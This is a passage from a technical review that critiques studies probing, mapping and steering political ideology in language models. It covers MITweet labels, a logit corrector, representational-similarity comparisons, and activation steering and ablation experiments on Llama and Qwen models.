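| Diplomatic strategy | Globalism | Isolationism | 711 | 421 | 440 |
| Military force | Militarism | Pacifism | 132 | 575 | 1,130 |
| Social development | Revolution | Gradual reform | 1,236 | 287 | 214 |
| Justice orientation | Fair results | Fair procedures | 3,058 | 281 | 113 |
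| Personal right | Social responsibility | Individual rights | 171 | 241 | 3,104 |

Some of these poles are the reverse of what an American reader would expect. Pacifism and support for individual rights are both on the right. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a tweet that calls the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* a setback for human rights is left on the "ethical pursuit" dimension and right on the "personal right" dimension.

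Military force and personal right account for 4,234 of the 5,957 "right" labels, or 71%. Nearly four-fifths of the "right" labels on personal right are on tweets that Liu and colleagues collected under women's rights or abortion, and 95% of those on military force are on tweets about the war in Ukraine. So a tweet labeled "right" usually defends individual rights or objects to a war. A model that calls such a tweet left-wing is wrong by MITweet's definitions, but it may be following ordinary American usage.

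The facets are also hard to combine into one axis. Chatterjee and Bauer (2026), in *Beyond Ideological Similarity*, trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to predict whether tweets were labelled left, centre or right. They scored it with macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The F1 for a class is high only if the classifier finds most members of the class and raises few false alarms. When the training and test tweets covered the same facets, RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 50.7% and mistook 33% of the left and right tweets for their opposites. On facets left out of the training data, macro-F1 fell to 27.5% and these reversals rose to 62%.

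Guessing at random between left and right would reverse only half of them. Part of the problem may be that a classifier trained on mostly left-leaning facets will tend to label a new one "left". But the *Roe* tweet shows a deeper obstacle, because a single left–right score cannot place the same tweet on both sides.

MITweet can't test whether Xia and colleagues' method adapts a model to one person's political judgement, which they call "annotator-specific alignment" in their subtitle. Liu and colleagues had three of their 56 annotators label each tweet and used the majority label. They discarded the most disputed tweets, those on which all three annotators disagreed about a facet. The experiment therefore adapts a model to the consensus of a trained panel. Agreement still varied by facet. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, averaged 83 but was only 72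 for military force and 76 for personal right.

### The plots and the collapse to "left"

Xia and colleagues recorded hidden states at layer 28 of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. This is the last layer in Qwen, but Llama has four more. They used principal component analysis to plot the hidden states, which have thousands of dimensions, in two. The first axis is the direction along which the states vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. The method doesn't use the labels, so if left, centre and right tweets separate in the plot, it isn't because a probe was trained to separate them.

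The paper plots two facets, "Globalization" and "Economy". In both models, Xia and colleagues see the three classes roughly in order along a dominant direction, with centre tweets forming a dense band. They interpret the band as uncertainty near the middle. MITweet's definition of "centre" doesn't support that interpretation, because it requires a tweet to take a centrist position.

They give no number for how well the direction orders the groups, such as a correlation or the share of variation it accounts for. If the average positions of three groups fall on a line at random, the centre group lands between the other two a third of the time. The chance of this happening for two facets is one in nine. The second model adds little evidence because it reads the same tweets. It is also unclear which labels the plots use, since "Economy" and "Globalization" are not names of MITweet facets. "Economy"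 could be either of two facets, and "Globalization" is presumably diplomatic strategy.

The other evidence is a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gave each answer for each true label. Xia and colleagues asked Qwen to classify the tweets without giving it any examples, and report that it answered "left" almost every time, whatever the true label.

Xia and colleagues' own accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with such a complete collapse. Always answering "left" would give a macro-F1 of about 20% to 22%, because the F1 for centre and right would be zero. Qwen's macro-F1 was 36.55%, so it must have given a fair number of other answers, unless the matrix covers only some of the tweets. They also don't report a test with the three options in a different order, so a tendency to choose the first option could explain some of the collapse.

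### Is the representation wrong, or the readout?

Xia and colleagues argue that the hidden states are in reasonable order but the readout strongly favors "left". Suppose five tweets have positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 along some direction in the hidden state, in the same order that people would put them. If the readout answers "left" for everything below 3, it will label all five tweets "left" despite their correct order. The answers and the confusion matrix would be the same if the model had placed all five tweets at a single point below 3.

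One could distinguish these cases using the model's logits, the scores for the possible answers before conversion to probabilities. If the logit for "right" minus the logit for "left" is usually higher for right-wing tweets than for left-wing ones, the readout still carries the political information and only its threshold is off. Adding a separate constant to each answer's logit would then correct most of the answers. If that doesn't work but a probe on the hidden state can separate the tweets, the information is present but the readout doesn't use it. If the probe also fails, the hidden state may not contain the information, at least not in linear form.

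MITweet raises another possibility, that the model's meanings of "left", "centre" and "right" differ from the dataset's. Xia and colleagues tried a prompt that explained the three labels for each facet. It raised accuracy by only about 4 percentage points in each model and lowered macro-F1 by 4 to 5, so explaining the definitions didn't solve the problem. The models may have understood the definitions but been unable to apply them, or models of this size may tend to use the usual meaning of "left" whatever definition is in the prompt.

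### The two-part corrector

Xia and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and adjust its three logits, $z_L$, $z_C$ and $z_R$. Two probes read the hidden state $h$:

$$s = v_s \cdot h + b_s, \qquad g = \ln\!\left(1 + e^{\,v_g \cdot h + b_g}\right)$$

The first score, $s$, can be positive or negative and moves the answer between left and right. The second, $g$, is always positive and moves it towards the centre. The new logits are

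$$\hat z_L = z_L - s - \tfrac{1}{2}g, \qquad \hat z_C = z_C + \mu g, \qquad \hat z_R = z_R + \mu s - \tfrac{1}{2}g$$

where $\mu$ is a number between 0 and 1 that training also adjusts. For example, take a model that leans strongly towards "left", and let $\mu$ be 0.5.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Original probabilities | 63% | 14% | 23% |
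| New logits if $s = 1.2$, $g = 0.4$ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| New probabilities | 23% | 26% | 51% |
| New logits if $s = 0.2$, $g = 1.5$ | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| New probabilities | 37% | 45% | 18% |

A large $s$ changes the answer to "right", and a large $g$ changes it to "centre". In Xia and colleagues' data, $g$ averaged about 0.32 on centre tweets that the model had called left. Even with $\mu$ at its maximum of 1, that raises "centre" by only 0.48 relative to "left", enough to change a close call but not a confident answer.

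They trained the corrector on 20% of the labels for each facet. Accuracy rose by about 20 points in both models.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Macro-F1 before | Macro-F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.93% | 65.88% | 36.55% | 48.38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.96% | 66.83% | 37.43% | 50.84% |

Giving the models five worked examples per class in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points and barely changed macro-F1.

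The corrector's $v_s$ and $v_g$ each have one weight for every number in the hidden state. Llama's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the corrector has 8,195 trained parameters, including the two constants and $\mu$. This is many more than the "handful of scalar parameters" that Xia and colleagues say they train. If each facet has its own corrector, the one for church and state has about 14 training labels, and they mention no penalty on large weights.

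### How far do label frequencies go?

A corrector can raise accuracy without using any information from the tweets. If both weight vectors were zero, $s$ and $g$ would be constants, and training could set them to favour the most common label in each facet. On the personal right facet, where 88% of the labels are "right", this would be enough to turn a very low score into a high one.

Liu and colleagues' label counts show how well such rules would do. Accuracy and macro-F1 both differ greatly depending on whether they are calculated by pooling all 17,105 labels or by averaging over the twelve facets.

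| Rule | Accuracy, pooled | Accuracy, facet average | Macro-F1, pooled | Macro-F1, facet average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "left" | 48.7% | 47.4% | 21.8% | 19.9% |
| "Right" on military force and personal right, "left" elsewhere | 71.7% | 58.9% | 51.6% | 24.0% |
| Each facet's most common label | 72.2% | 62.4% | 57.6% | 25.2% |

Xia and colleagues don't say which method they used. If they pooled the labels, the rule in the last row beats both corrected models on both measures, and the experiment gives no evidence that the corrector learned anything about individual tweets.

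The paper's scores are probably averages over facets, because the 62.50% accuracy and 41.72% macro-F1 it lists for a fine-tuned model, BERTweet, are actually Liu and colleagues' facet averages for another model, BERT. If so, answering with each facet's most common label would account for about 17 of Qwen's 21 points of added accuracy and 15 of Llama's 20. It would not account for the corrected models' macro-F1 scores of 48% and 51%, since that strategy scores only 25%. The corrector must then be distinguishing tweets within facets, so macro-F1 is the better evidence that the hidden states contain usable information.

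The correct figures also change the comparison with fine-tuned models. Liu and colleagues' BERTweet had an accuracy of 64.51%, or 65.88% with extra keywords in the input, the same as the corrected Qwen. Its best macro-F1 was 42.68%. The corrected models therefore lead by at most one point in accuracy but by 6 to 8 points in macro-F1, after training on far fewer labels.

The simplest control would be to train only the constants and compare them with the full corrector. Another would be to shuffle the tweets' labels within each facet, which preserves the label frequencies but breaks their link to the text. Any gain that remains after shuffling can't come from political information in the hidden state.

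Xia and colleagues also give results for the five facets on which they say zero-shot Llama did worst, meaning Llama without any worked examples.

| Facet | F1 before | F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal right | 0.0730 | 0.3730 | 0.3000 |
| Military force | 0.1400 | 0.4200 | 0.2800 |
| State structure | 0.3439 | 0.5439 | 0.2000 |
| Church and state | 0.3238 | 0.5038 | 0.1800 |
| Diplomatic strategy | 0.4843 | 0.5943 | 0.1100 |

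These numbers may be unreliable. All five gains end in two zeros, which would be very unlikely if Xia and colleagues had measured both columns to four decimal places, so they may have added rounded gains to the original scores. The selection of facets is also puzzling. If diplomatic strategy, at 0.4843, were among the five worst, the other seven would score at least as high and Llama's facet average would be at least 39.6%, but the paper reports 37.43%.

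The top of the table is still informative, because the two lowest scores are for the two facets where MITweet's labels differ most from American usage. On the "personal right" facet, always answering "right" would give an F1 of 0.31, so label frequency could account for most of the improvement there.

One of the paper's examples of a successful correction shows the same confusion over definitions. The text is "Military action is necessary to defend national interests", and the corrector changes the answer from "left" to "right". Liu and colleagues' definitions place militarism on the left, so the original answer was correct.

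### How to compare two spaces

A direct test of whether a model's ideological space matches the human one needs the same items in both. For example, it could use political parties whose positions political scientists have mapped and whose names or manifestos the model can process.

MITweet would allow a modest test of order within a facet. A researcher could train a probe on only the left and right tweets, then apply it to the centre tweets. If the model represents the facet as a scale, most centre tweets should fall between the other two groups. This test would give a numerical measure of the ordering, which readers can only judge by eye from Xia and colleagues' plots. Tweets labelled with graded positions would allow a better test, because they would also show whether the probe correctly orders tweets on the same side.

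Representational similarity analysis tests more of the structure by comparing pairwise distances. For $n$ parties, one calculates the distance between every pair in the human space and again in the model's, then correlates the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ distances. The comparison involves no training, the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, and rotating or uniformly enlarging either one doesn't change the result.

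Procrustes fitting lays one map over the other. If $p_i$ is party $i$'s position on the human map and $q_i$ its position on the model's, the method finds the rotation or reflection $R$, the scale $c$ and the shift $t$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert p_i - (c\,R\,q_i + t)\rVert^2$$

The remaining error shows how much of the human map the model's map fails to reproduce.

Four imaginary parties illustrate how these measures differ from a probe. On the human map, they occupy the corners of a square, with economic and cultural positions of −1 or 1. The model stores the economic position unchanged but multiplies the cultural one by 0.1. Linear probes recover both positions perfectly, since the cultural probe can multiply by 10. But in the model's space, parties that differ only on culture are 0.2 apart, while those that differ only on economics are 2 apart. The correlation between the human and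 model distances is 0.50, and Procrustes fitting leaves 40% of the variation in the human map unexplained.

A probe can therefore be perfectly accurate even when the model's structure is a poor match for human ideological space. Probes show whether a model has information about culture, while the distances show whether it gives cultural differences as much weight as people do.

A distance correlation also needs a ceiling and a floor for comparison. A model can't be expected to match people better than they match one another, so agreement between people can serve as the ceiling. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), people and models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, and the researchers measured human agreement by randomly splitting the participants into two groups and comparing them. For the floor, *From Associations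 to Activations* (2026) compares each layer's distances with the model's own word associations and with two older language tools, FastText and BERT.

A high correlation between human and model structure may have nothing to do with ideology. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes agreement between people and models in an odd-one-out task to how concrete the words are. In politics, party and country are obvious possible confounds. If both a human map and a model separate European parties from American ones, many of the distances will agree even if the model doesn't represent who is to the left of whom.

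Distances between complete hidden states reflect topic, tone, length and everything else the model encodes, so their correlation with human ideological distances could be low even if the model represents political positions very well. Selecting directions with a probe first would remove much of this unrelated variation, but the probe's training would then pull the measured structure towards the human one. A reasonable compromise is to find the directions using some parties and compare distances among others.

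Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, come closer to a proper comparison, although not for politics. They took 301 words that Americans had rated on 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and soft–hard. For each scale, they used ten pairs of opposites to find a direction in the model's embedding matrix, the table that gives each token its fixed starting vector. The words' positions along these directions correlated with the human ratings, with coefficients between 0.3 and 0.7. Because the directions came from the opposites, the match couldn't have come from training a probe on the ratings.

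Kozlowski and colleagues then compared how the scales relate to one another. In the human ratings, three dimensions account for most differences between words: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. In the models, three similar dimensions captured 40% to 55% of the variation. They also tried adjusting the space with a transformation from Park and colleagues, who introduced the causal inner product. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%, presumably because people's associations do overlap.

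The survey included a liberal–conservative scale, but Kozlowski and colleagues dropped it because the ratings varied too much for a reliable estimate. If people disagree widely about which words are conservative, there may be no single human ideological space for a model to match. A comparison would then have to specify whose ratings it uses, such as Democrats' or Republicans'.

### Maps built from answers

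Several studies place models and people on a common political map, but they use the models' answers rather than their hidden states. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, had models vote on thousands of Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliamentary motions. They fitted a formula that predicts parties' positions in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey from their votes, then applied it to the models. When they tested this method on the parties, leaving out one at a time, votes predicted 81% to 97% of the variation in the experts' scores.

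That validates the formula for parties, of which there are only 9 to 15 in each country, but models may not vote like parties. In the Spanish data, models form what Chen and colleagues call a "strikingly linear cluster". This could mean that they share an ideological axis, or only that some models vote "for" more readily than others. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* places models among members of Congress in a similar way, by adding the models' hypothetical votes to the members' real ones before estimating the map.

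Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, offer the most detailed measurements so far. They used data from 1,991 Chilean adults who saw pairs of policy proposals on a website in 2019 and chose which they would prioritise. They asked open-weight models from three families (Qwen3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3) to make the same choices in the role of each participant. The prompt gave the person's age, sex and political self-placement from 1 to 10, and the model could answer only A or B. They analysed only these answers, not the models' hidden states, so their results can't confirm or refute Xia and colleagues' claim about internal structure.

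Fuentes-Jofre and Candia fitted one two-dimensional map to the human choices and a separate one to each model's choices. Each map places both participants and proposals. They used Procrustes fitting to align each model's 90 proposals with the human ones, then applied the same rotation, scaling and shift to the synthetic participants. They have a patent application pending for the mapping method.

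Across the 27 combinations of model and sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are), the synthetic participants' variance was 0.4% to 6.2% of the human value. The distances between proposals correlated with the human distances at only 0.023 to 0.136. Similar experiments with 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults gave somewhat better matches. Averaged over versions of the prompt, the variance was 9% to 11% of the human value in France, with distance correlations of 0.24 to 0.31, and 3% to 4% in Brazil, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.18.

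The models clearly didn't reproduce the human map in Chile, but the variance figures probably exaggerate how alike the synthetic participants are. Procrustes fitting shrinks a map that matches poorly, because the least-squares error is then smallest when all the model's points sit near the middle. The variance of the fitted proposals divided by that of the human proposals equals the share of variation that the fit explains. That share was 60% in the four-party example, but it averages only about 1.7% for two unrelated maps of 90 randomly scattered points.

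Fuentes-Jofre and Candia applied the same small scale to the participants, so a mismatch between the proposals would look like a lack of variety among the people. Their table fits this explanation. Across the 27 combinations, participant variance correlates at about 0.7 with the distance correlation for proposals. They repeated the mapping from 30 random starting points, and the models' variance was always below the human variance. But this doesn't address the problem, because every repetition used the same kind of fitting. Dividing the participants' variance by the proposals' variance within each map would avoid the problem.

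Such short descriptions also make some narrowing unavoidable. The 1,991 adults had only 607 different combinations of age, sex and self-placement. At temperature zero, a model gives the same answer to the same pair of proposals for any two people with the same description, however different those people really are.

The human map is also an unreliable standard. It predicted 66.2% of the choices that Fuentes-Jofre and Candia held out, slightly less than the 67.9% predicted by ranking proposals by popularity, regardless of who was choosing. The map does contain some political information, since adding people's positions on it to their demographic details raised the accuracy of classifying them as left or right from 52% to 67%. But a low distance correlation could partly reflect noise in the human positions. Comparing maps fitted to two random halves of the Chileans would show how much.

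The size of the left-right gap relative to the overall spread doesn't depend on the scale. For the largest Qwen model at temperature zero, the gap between the average left-wing and right-wing participant was 59.4% of the human gap, while the overall spread was only about 25% of the human spread (the square root of 6.2%). Relative to the spread, left and right were therefore 2.4 times as far apart as among real Chileans. The model seems to have greatly exaggerated how closely people's preferences follow their self-placement.

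The model also sometimes misinterpreted the ideology number in its prompt. For each proposal, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia calculated how much more the right liked it than the left did, and correlated the results for people and for the model. In Chile the correlation was −0.44, so the model tended to get the direction of the left-right divide wrong. After they added a note to the prompt that 1 meant extreme left and 10 extreme right, the correlation rose to 0.41.

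Hidden states also depend on the prompt, so measurements of their alignment with human views could be just as sensitive to wording. Researchers could easily extend the Chilean experiment to hidden states, because all the models it used are open-weight. They could record the hidden state just before each A or B, with and without the note, and test whether it encoded the correct political order of the participants when the answers reversed that order.

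## Does pushing along the direction change what the model writes?

Pushing along a political probe direction changes what a model writes, at least in the small models researchers have tested. Kim and colleagues used this method to make three chat models' essays more liberal or conservative, and Tam used it to get Llama 3.1 to give opposite answers to the same prompt. But neither study measured how much a model relies on the direction when nobody pushes along it. This matters because a probe can easily read information that a model doesn't use for its task.

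### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one set only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained with mixed tenses were about as accurate, at 80% to 83%.

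Much of the information came from the word representations the networks started with, which an earlier system had learned from general text. When Ravichander and colleagues started networks with random numbers instead, accuracy on tense fell to between 60% and 63%. A language model likewise learns about politics from its pretraining text, and may carry information about a senator through tasks where politics doesn't matter.

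In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information by removing it. They worked with BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe, removed the directions it used, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they checked whether BERT could still predict words.

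Linear probes identified the first word of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, cut that accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing an equal number of random directions cut it only to 90%, so most of the drop came from losing the part-of-speech directions specifically.

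In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases begin lowered prediction accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by about 0.3. So whether a model uses certain information can depend on the task. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to be conclusive.

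A probe can predict ideology from a direction that doesn't affect what the model writes, because later layers may not use that direction. Suppose a hidden state contains a senator's position $p$ twice, as $(p, p)$, and the later layers use only the second number. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ predicts the position perfectly, but changing the first number has no effect on the output.

### Steering and ablation

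Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to a hidden state, usually at every token the model generates:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The sign of $\alpha$ decides which way the push goes and its size decides how hard. Ablation removes whatever the hidden state contains along a direction. If $\hat w$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1, then

$$h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w$$

After this step the projection onto $\hat w$ is zero for every text.

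Steering along the probe direction always changes the probe score, by simple arithmetic. Its effect on the text depends on the layers that follow. Let $g$ be a list of how much some output, such as the logit of a particular word, changes when each number in the hidden state rises slightly. For a small push, the output changes by about

$$\alpha\,(g \cdot v)$$

A probe's accuracy depends on how hidden states vary with the labels, while the effect of steering depends on $g$. In the senator example, $g$ is $(0, 1)$ and the probe direction is $(1, 0)$, so their dot product is zero.

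Steering with a probe's weights can change more than the intended concept. In the earlier example of heated tweets, the hidden state was $(s + n, n)$, with $s$ for ideology and $n$ for heat, and the best probe was $(1, -1)$. Adding this probe direction raises $s$ by 2 and lowers $n$ by 1, so the steered state represents a tweet that is further right and calmer. Adding the difference between the party averages, $(1, 0)$ after scaling, would change only ideology. Kim and colleagues steer with probe weights, as does Tam.

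### Steering essays on nine issues

Kim and colleagues asked Llama 2 chat, Mistral and Vicuna to write a statement about an issue, and started the answer with "Regarding [issue], I believe that". While the model wrote, they changed the output $x$ of the most predictive attention heads to

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\hat\sigma\,\hat\theta$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the head's probe weights and $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations. They used seven strengths, from −30 to 30 in steps of 10, and steered 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 or 96 heads at once. With three models and nine issues, this makes 1,134 essays, one for each combination.

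OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the political slant of each essay from 1 to 7. To check the ratings, Kim and colleagues had ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rate 21 of the essays. The average human rating agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, all 21 essays came from Llama 2, so the check is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o rated the other two models. The prompt to GPT-4o defined 1 as "strongly conservative", but in the results low numbers mean liberal. Kim and colleagues presumably reversed the scale before the analysis, because their sample essays become more conservative as $\alpha$ rises.

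With 64 or more heads, the correlation between $\alpha$ and the rating was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that the push accounts for roughly 37% of the variation in Llama 2's ratings and about 15% in the other two. Some of the rest comes from differences between issues. The correlation was positive for all nine issues, but steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because people hold a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion.

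Steering changes more than vocabulary in the sample essays. Llama 2 wrote about "systemic injustices" in the immigration system when steered left, but when steered right it wrote that immigration should be limited to what the country needs and warned against "socialism or globalism". The steered model isn't always consistent, though. At $\alpha = 20$, it wrote that people should be able to marry anyone they choose, whatever their gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman.

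When the push exceeded 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the responses coherent, and at −50 Mistral repeated "or are not able to work" over and over. The strongest pushes in the main experiment are close to this range, which limits how far we can trust steering as evidence of conservative or liberal thought inside the model.

Kim and colleagues also steered Llama 2 as it wrote essays about two events that happened after its training data ended, a nuclear energy law and the 2023 strike at American carmakers. They gave the model a list of facts about each event. The correlations were 0.479 and 0.470, from 21 essays per event. The model can't have memorised partisan reactions to these events, so it must have applied more general associations, such as the one between the right and distrust of foreign energy suppliers.

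### Late layers predict well but steer badly

Kim and colleagues then steered Llama 2 in only one part of the network at a time. Steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540 with the ratings, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 had practically no effect (−0.022).

Yet probes on the late layers work well. The probe on Llama 2's seventh-best head, in layer 26, had a rank correlation of 0.840 with DW-NOMINATE, almost as high as the best head's. In Vicuna, five of the ten best heads, including the best one, are in layer 22 or later. Someone who used probe accuracy alone to choose which heads to steer would therefore include some where steering may not change what the model writes.

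One explanation is that the late heads carry political information the model has already used. The comparison may also have been uneven. Most of the best heads are in the middle layers, so if Kim and colleagues divided the 96 best heads between the two groups, the late group had fewer. They also found that steering fewer heads has less effect. A late push also leaves fewer layers to turn it into different words. Steering the same number of heads in each group, and matching the total push, would remove the most obvious of these problems.

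### Tam's interventions at layer 18

Kim and colleagues changed the small outputs of many attention heads, whereas Tam changed the whole hidden state at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the direction of a probe that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. Tam chose 150 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences about contested issues, and had the model complete them with the direction removed from the hidden state, or with the state pushed left or right along it.

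| Prompt | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All would | Worsen care and limit doctors' freedom | Insure every American | Be "a nightmare for taxpayers" |
| Raising the minimum wage to 15 dollars would | Help low-paid workers but risk some jobs | Raise pay for about 41 million workers | Cost the average family about 1,200 dollars a year |
| Repealing Obamacare would | Cause a public health crisis | Be "reckless" | Raise costs for people with existing conditions |
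| Packing the Supreme Court would be | A disaster for democracy | A "grave threat" to democracy | A power grab by Trump, though adding justices is constitutional |
| Bernie Sanders represents | Vermont in the Senate | Progressives and the working class | The radical left |

Tam describes three patterns. In some cases the model reverses its stance, as on Medicare for All. In others the register changes while the position stays the same. Both completions about Obamacare oppose repeal, but the one pushed left quotes a Democratic politician and the one pushed right cites medical associations. The model also invents sources. When pushed right on Medicare for All, it attributed a prediction of a 20–30% tax increase to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, but Tam could find no such statement.

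The table also contains counterexamples. In one, a conservative push produces an argument for keeping Obamacare, so it has not moved the model's position to the right. The two pushes look swapped on the Supreme Court, where the left push produces an attack on adding justices, which is mainly a Republican position, and the right push produces a defense of adding them.

Tam also pushed the model on prompts without overt political content. Asked where to move, it recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha and other cheap cities when pushed right. Tam counts the answer about which car to buy as unaffected, although the model named a Honda when pushed left and a Tesla and a Prius when pushed right. With one answer per condition, a reader can't separate the effect of a push from ordinary variation between the model's answers.

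Tam reports no rating procedure for these outputs and doesn't say how many of the 150 prompts produced each pattern. The published examples also leave out the model's normal completions, which matter most for judging the invented sources. With the direction removed, the model began its answer about the Supreme Court with an invented byline for the columnist Jonathan Turley. It can therefore make up a source without a partisan push, and steering may affect only whose name it picks.

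The size of the push is also unclear. Tam describes it both as proportional to the hidden state's existing projection and as 15–30% of the hidden state's length. The second description is more plausible, because under the first a positive $\alpha$ would push a left-leaning state further left, which doesn't fit the labels in the results. If the hidden state is no more aligned with the probe direction than with a random one, its component along the probe direction is about 1.6% of its length, and Tam's pushes were roughly ten to twenty times that size.

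### Would another direction have done the same?

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Tam reports steering with random directions of equal size. The steady trend from −30 to 30 in Kim and colleagues' results partly makes up for this, because a push that only damaged the model would tend to move the ratings the same way at both ends. But the trend can't rule out that the direction stands for something associated with ideology, such as religious language, and that a direction for religious language would have worked as well.

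A random-direction test is easy to run. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of whether models represent the correctness of answers, Qwen2-7B's results differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes each way along the learned direction. Pushing along random or perpendicular directions had no significant effect.

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that passing that test is weaker evidence than it sounds. They steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model away from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They adjusted the push along each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount, rather than matching the pushes by length, because two pushes of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

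The real direction had an effect of 4.23 on Luo and colleagues' scale, and none of 320 random directions reached it. But one random direction in twenty had an effect of at least 2.35, more than half as large. They also built 320 directions from the original pairs of examples after randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as sycophantic. Four of those had a larger effect than the real direction, but all four pointed nearly the same way as it did (cosine similarity above 0.80), so swapping labels doesn't guarantee an unrelated direction. A political version could pair Republican and Democratic tweets on the same topic, randomly swap the party labels within pairs, and report how similar each resulting direction is to the real one.

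Other work casts doubt on whether the political effects would carry over to different methods and strengths. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, steered five models, including Llama 3.1 8B, with the mean difference between left-leaning and right-leaning sentences. A language model then judged whether the steered response expressed the intended leaning more strongly than the normal one, without being told which was which. The steered response won 13.7% of the time for the left and 10.7% for the right. When the prompt asked for a stronger expression of the leaning instead, the response won 75.8% and 67.9% of the time. Ties counted against steering, so the low figures mean that steering rarely made a visible difference, not that it usually backfired. Stronger steering might have had a larger effect.

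High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee good steering either. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* covers 36 kinds of behaviour in Llama 2 chat. Even where steering worked on average, it had no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups separated well along the steering direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours, but it measured the distance between the groups without dividing by their spread, so groups that overlapped heavily could still count as far apart.

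### Three conclusions from one push

Kim and colleagues have good evidence that the direction can influence what a model writes. It is much harder to show that the model ordinarily uses the direction, or that it stores the information only there.

A large push can trigger a response that never occurs in normal use. For example, suppose the projection onto the probe direction, $u$, affects the model's output only through a later component that computes $\max(0, u - 5)$. If $u$ stays between −1 and 1 in ordinary text, that component always outputs zero. If a researcher pushes $u$ to 10, the component outputs 5, and the researcher would see a strong effect from a direction that normally has none.

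Swapping natural values avoids this problem. While the model processes a prompt about Ted Cruz, one would replace the projection with the value from the same prompt about Elizabeth Warren, leaving everything else alone:

$$h'_{\text{Cruz}} = h_{\text{Cruz}} + (\hat w \cdot h_{\text{Warren}} - \hat w \cdot h_{\text{Cruz}})\,\hat w$$

If the model then writes a speech noticeably closer to Warren's, it uses the direction when generating a senator's speech. If it still writes a typical Cruz speech, either the direction matters little for that task or the model has the same information elsewhere.

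Ablating a direction can also provide evidence about whether the model ordinarily uses it, but only if someone measures what the model loses, as the study of sentiment in film reviews did. No one has made a comparable measurement for Kim and colleagues' direction or Tam's.

### Why the concept survives ablation

Some of Tam's completions kept a political lean after ablation. The one about Medicare for All sounded conservative, and the one about Obamacare sounded liberal. Tam suggests that the model's own lean may be spread throughout its weights, that partisanship may occupy several directions, or that later layers may rebuild the signal from other information.

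The last of these happens in other models. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. They also found that removing a single direction is seldom enough. To erase whether a word begins a phrase, a yes-or-no property, they had to train 18 probes in a row and remove the direction each one found. Political information seems similarly widespread, since Kim and colleagues could predict lawmakers' scores from hundreds of different heads.

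Setting the projection to zero also isn't necessarily neutral. A logistic probe's boundary between the parties lies where $w \cdot h + b = 0$, so unless $b$ is zero, this puts every text on the same side. Replacing the projection with its average would be more natural.

Ablating a probe direction can also leave party readable in the same layer. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces a method of erasing concepts, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess on the usual measures of error if and only if all the classes have the same average hidden state. Ablating the probe direction makes the averages equal only if the difference between them lies entirely along that direction. In Tam's data it doesn't, because the mean difference separates the parties much less well than the probe does, and parallel directions would have the same AUC. Some linear probe could therefore still detect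 party at layer 18 after Tam's ablation, though perhaps not well.

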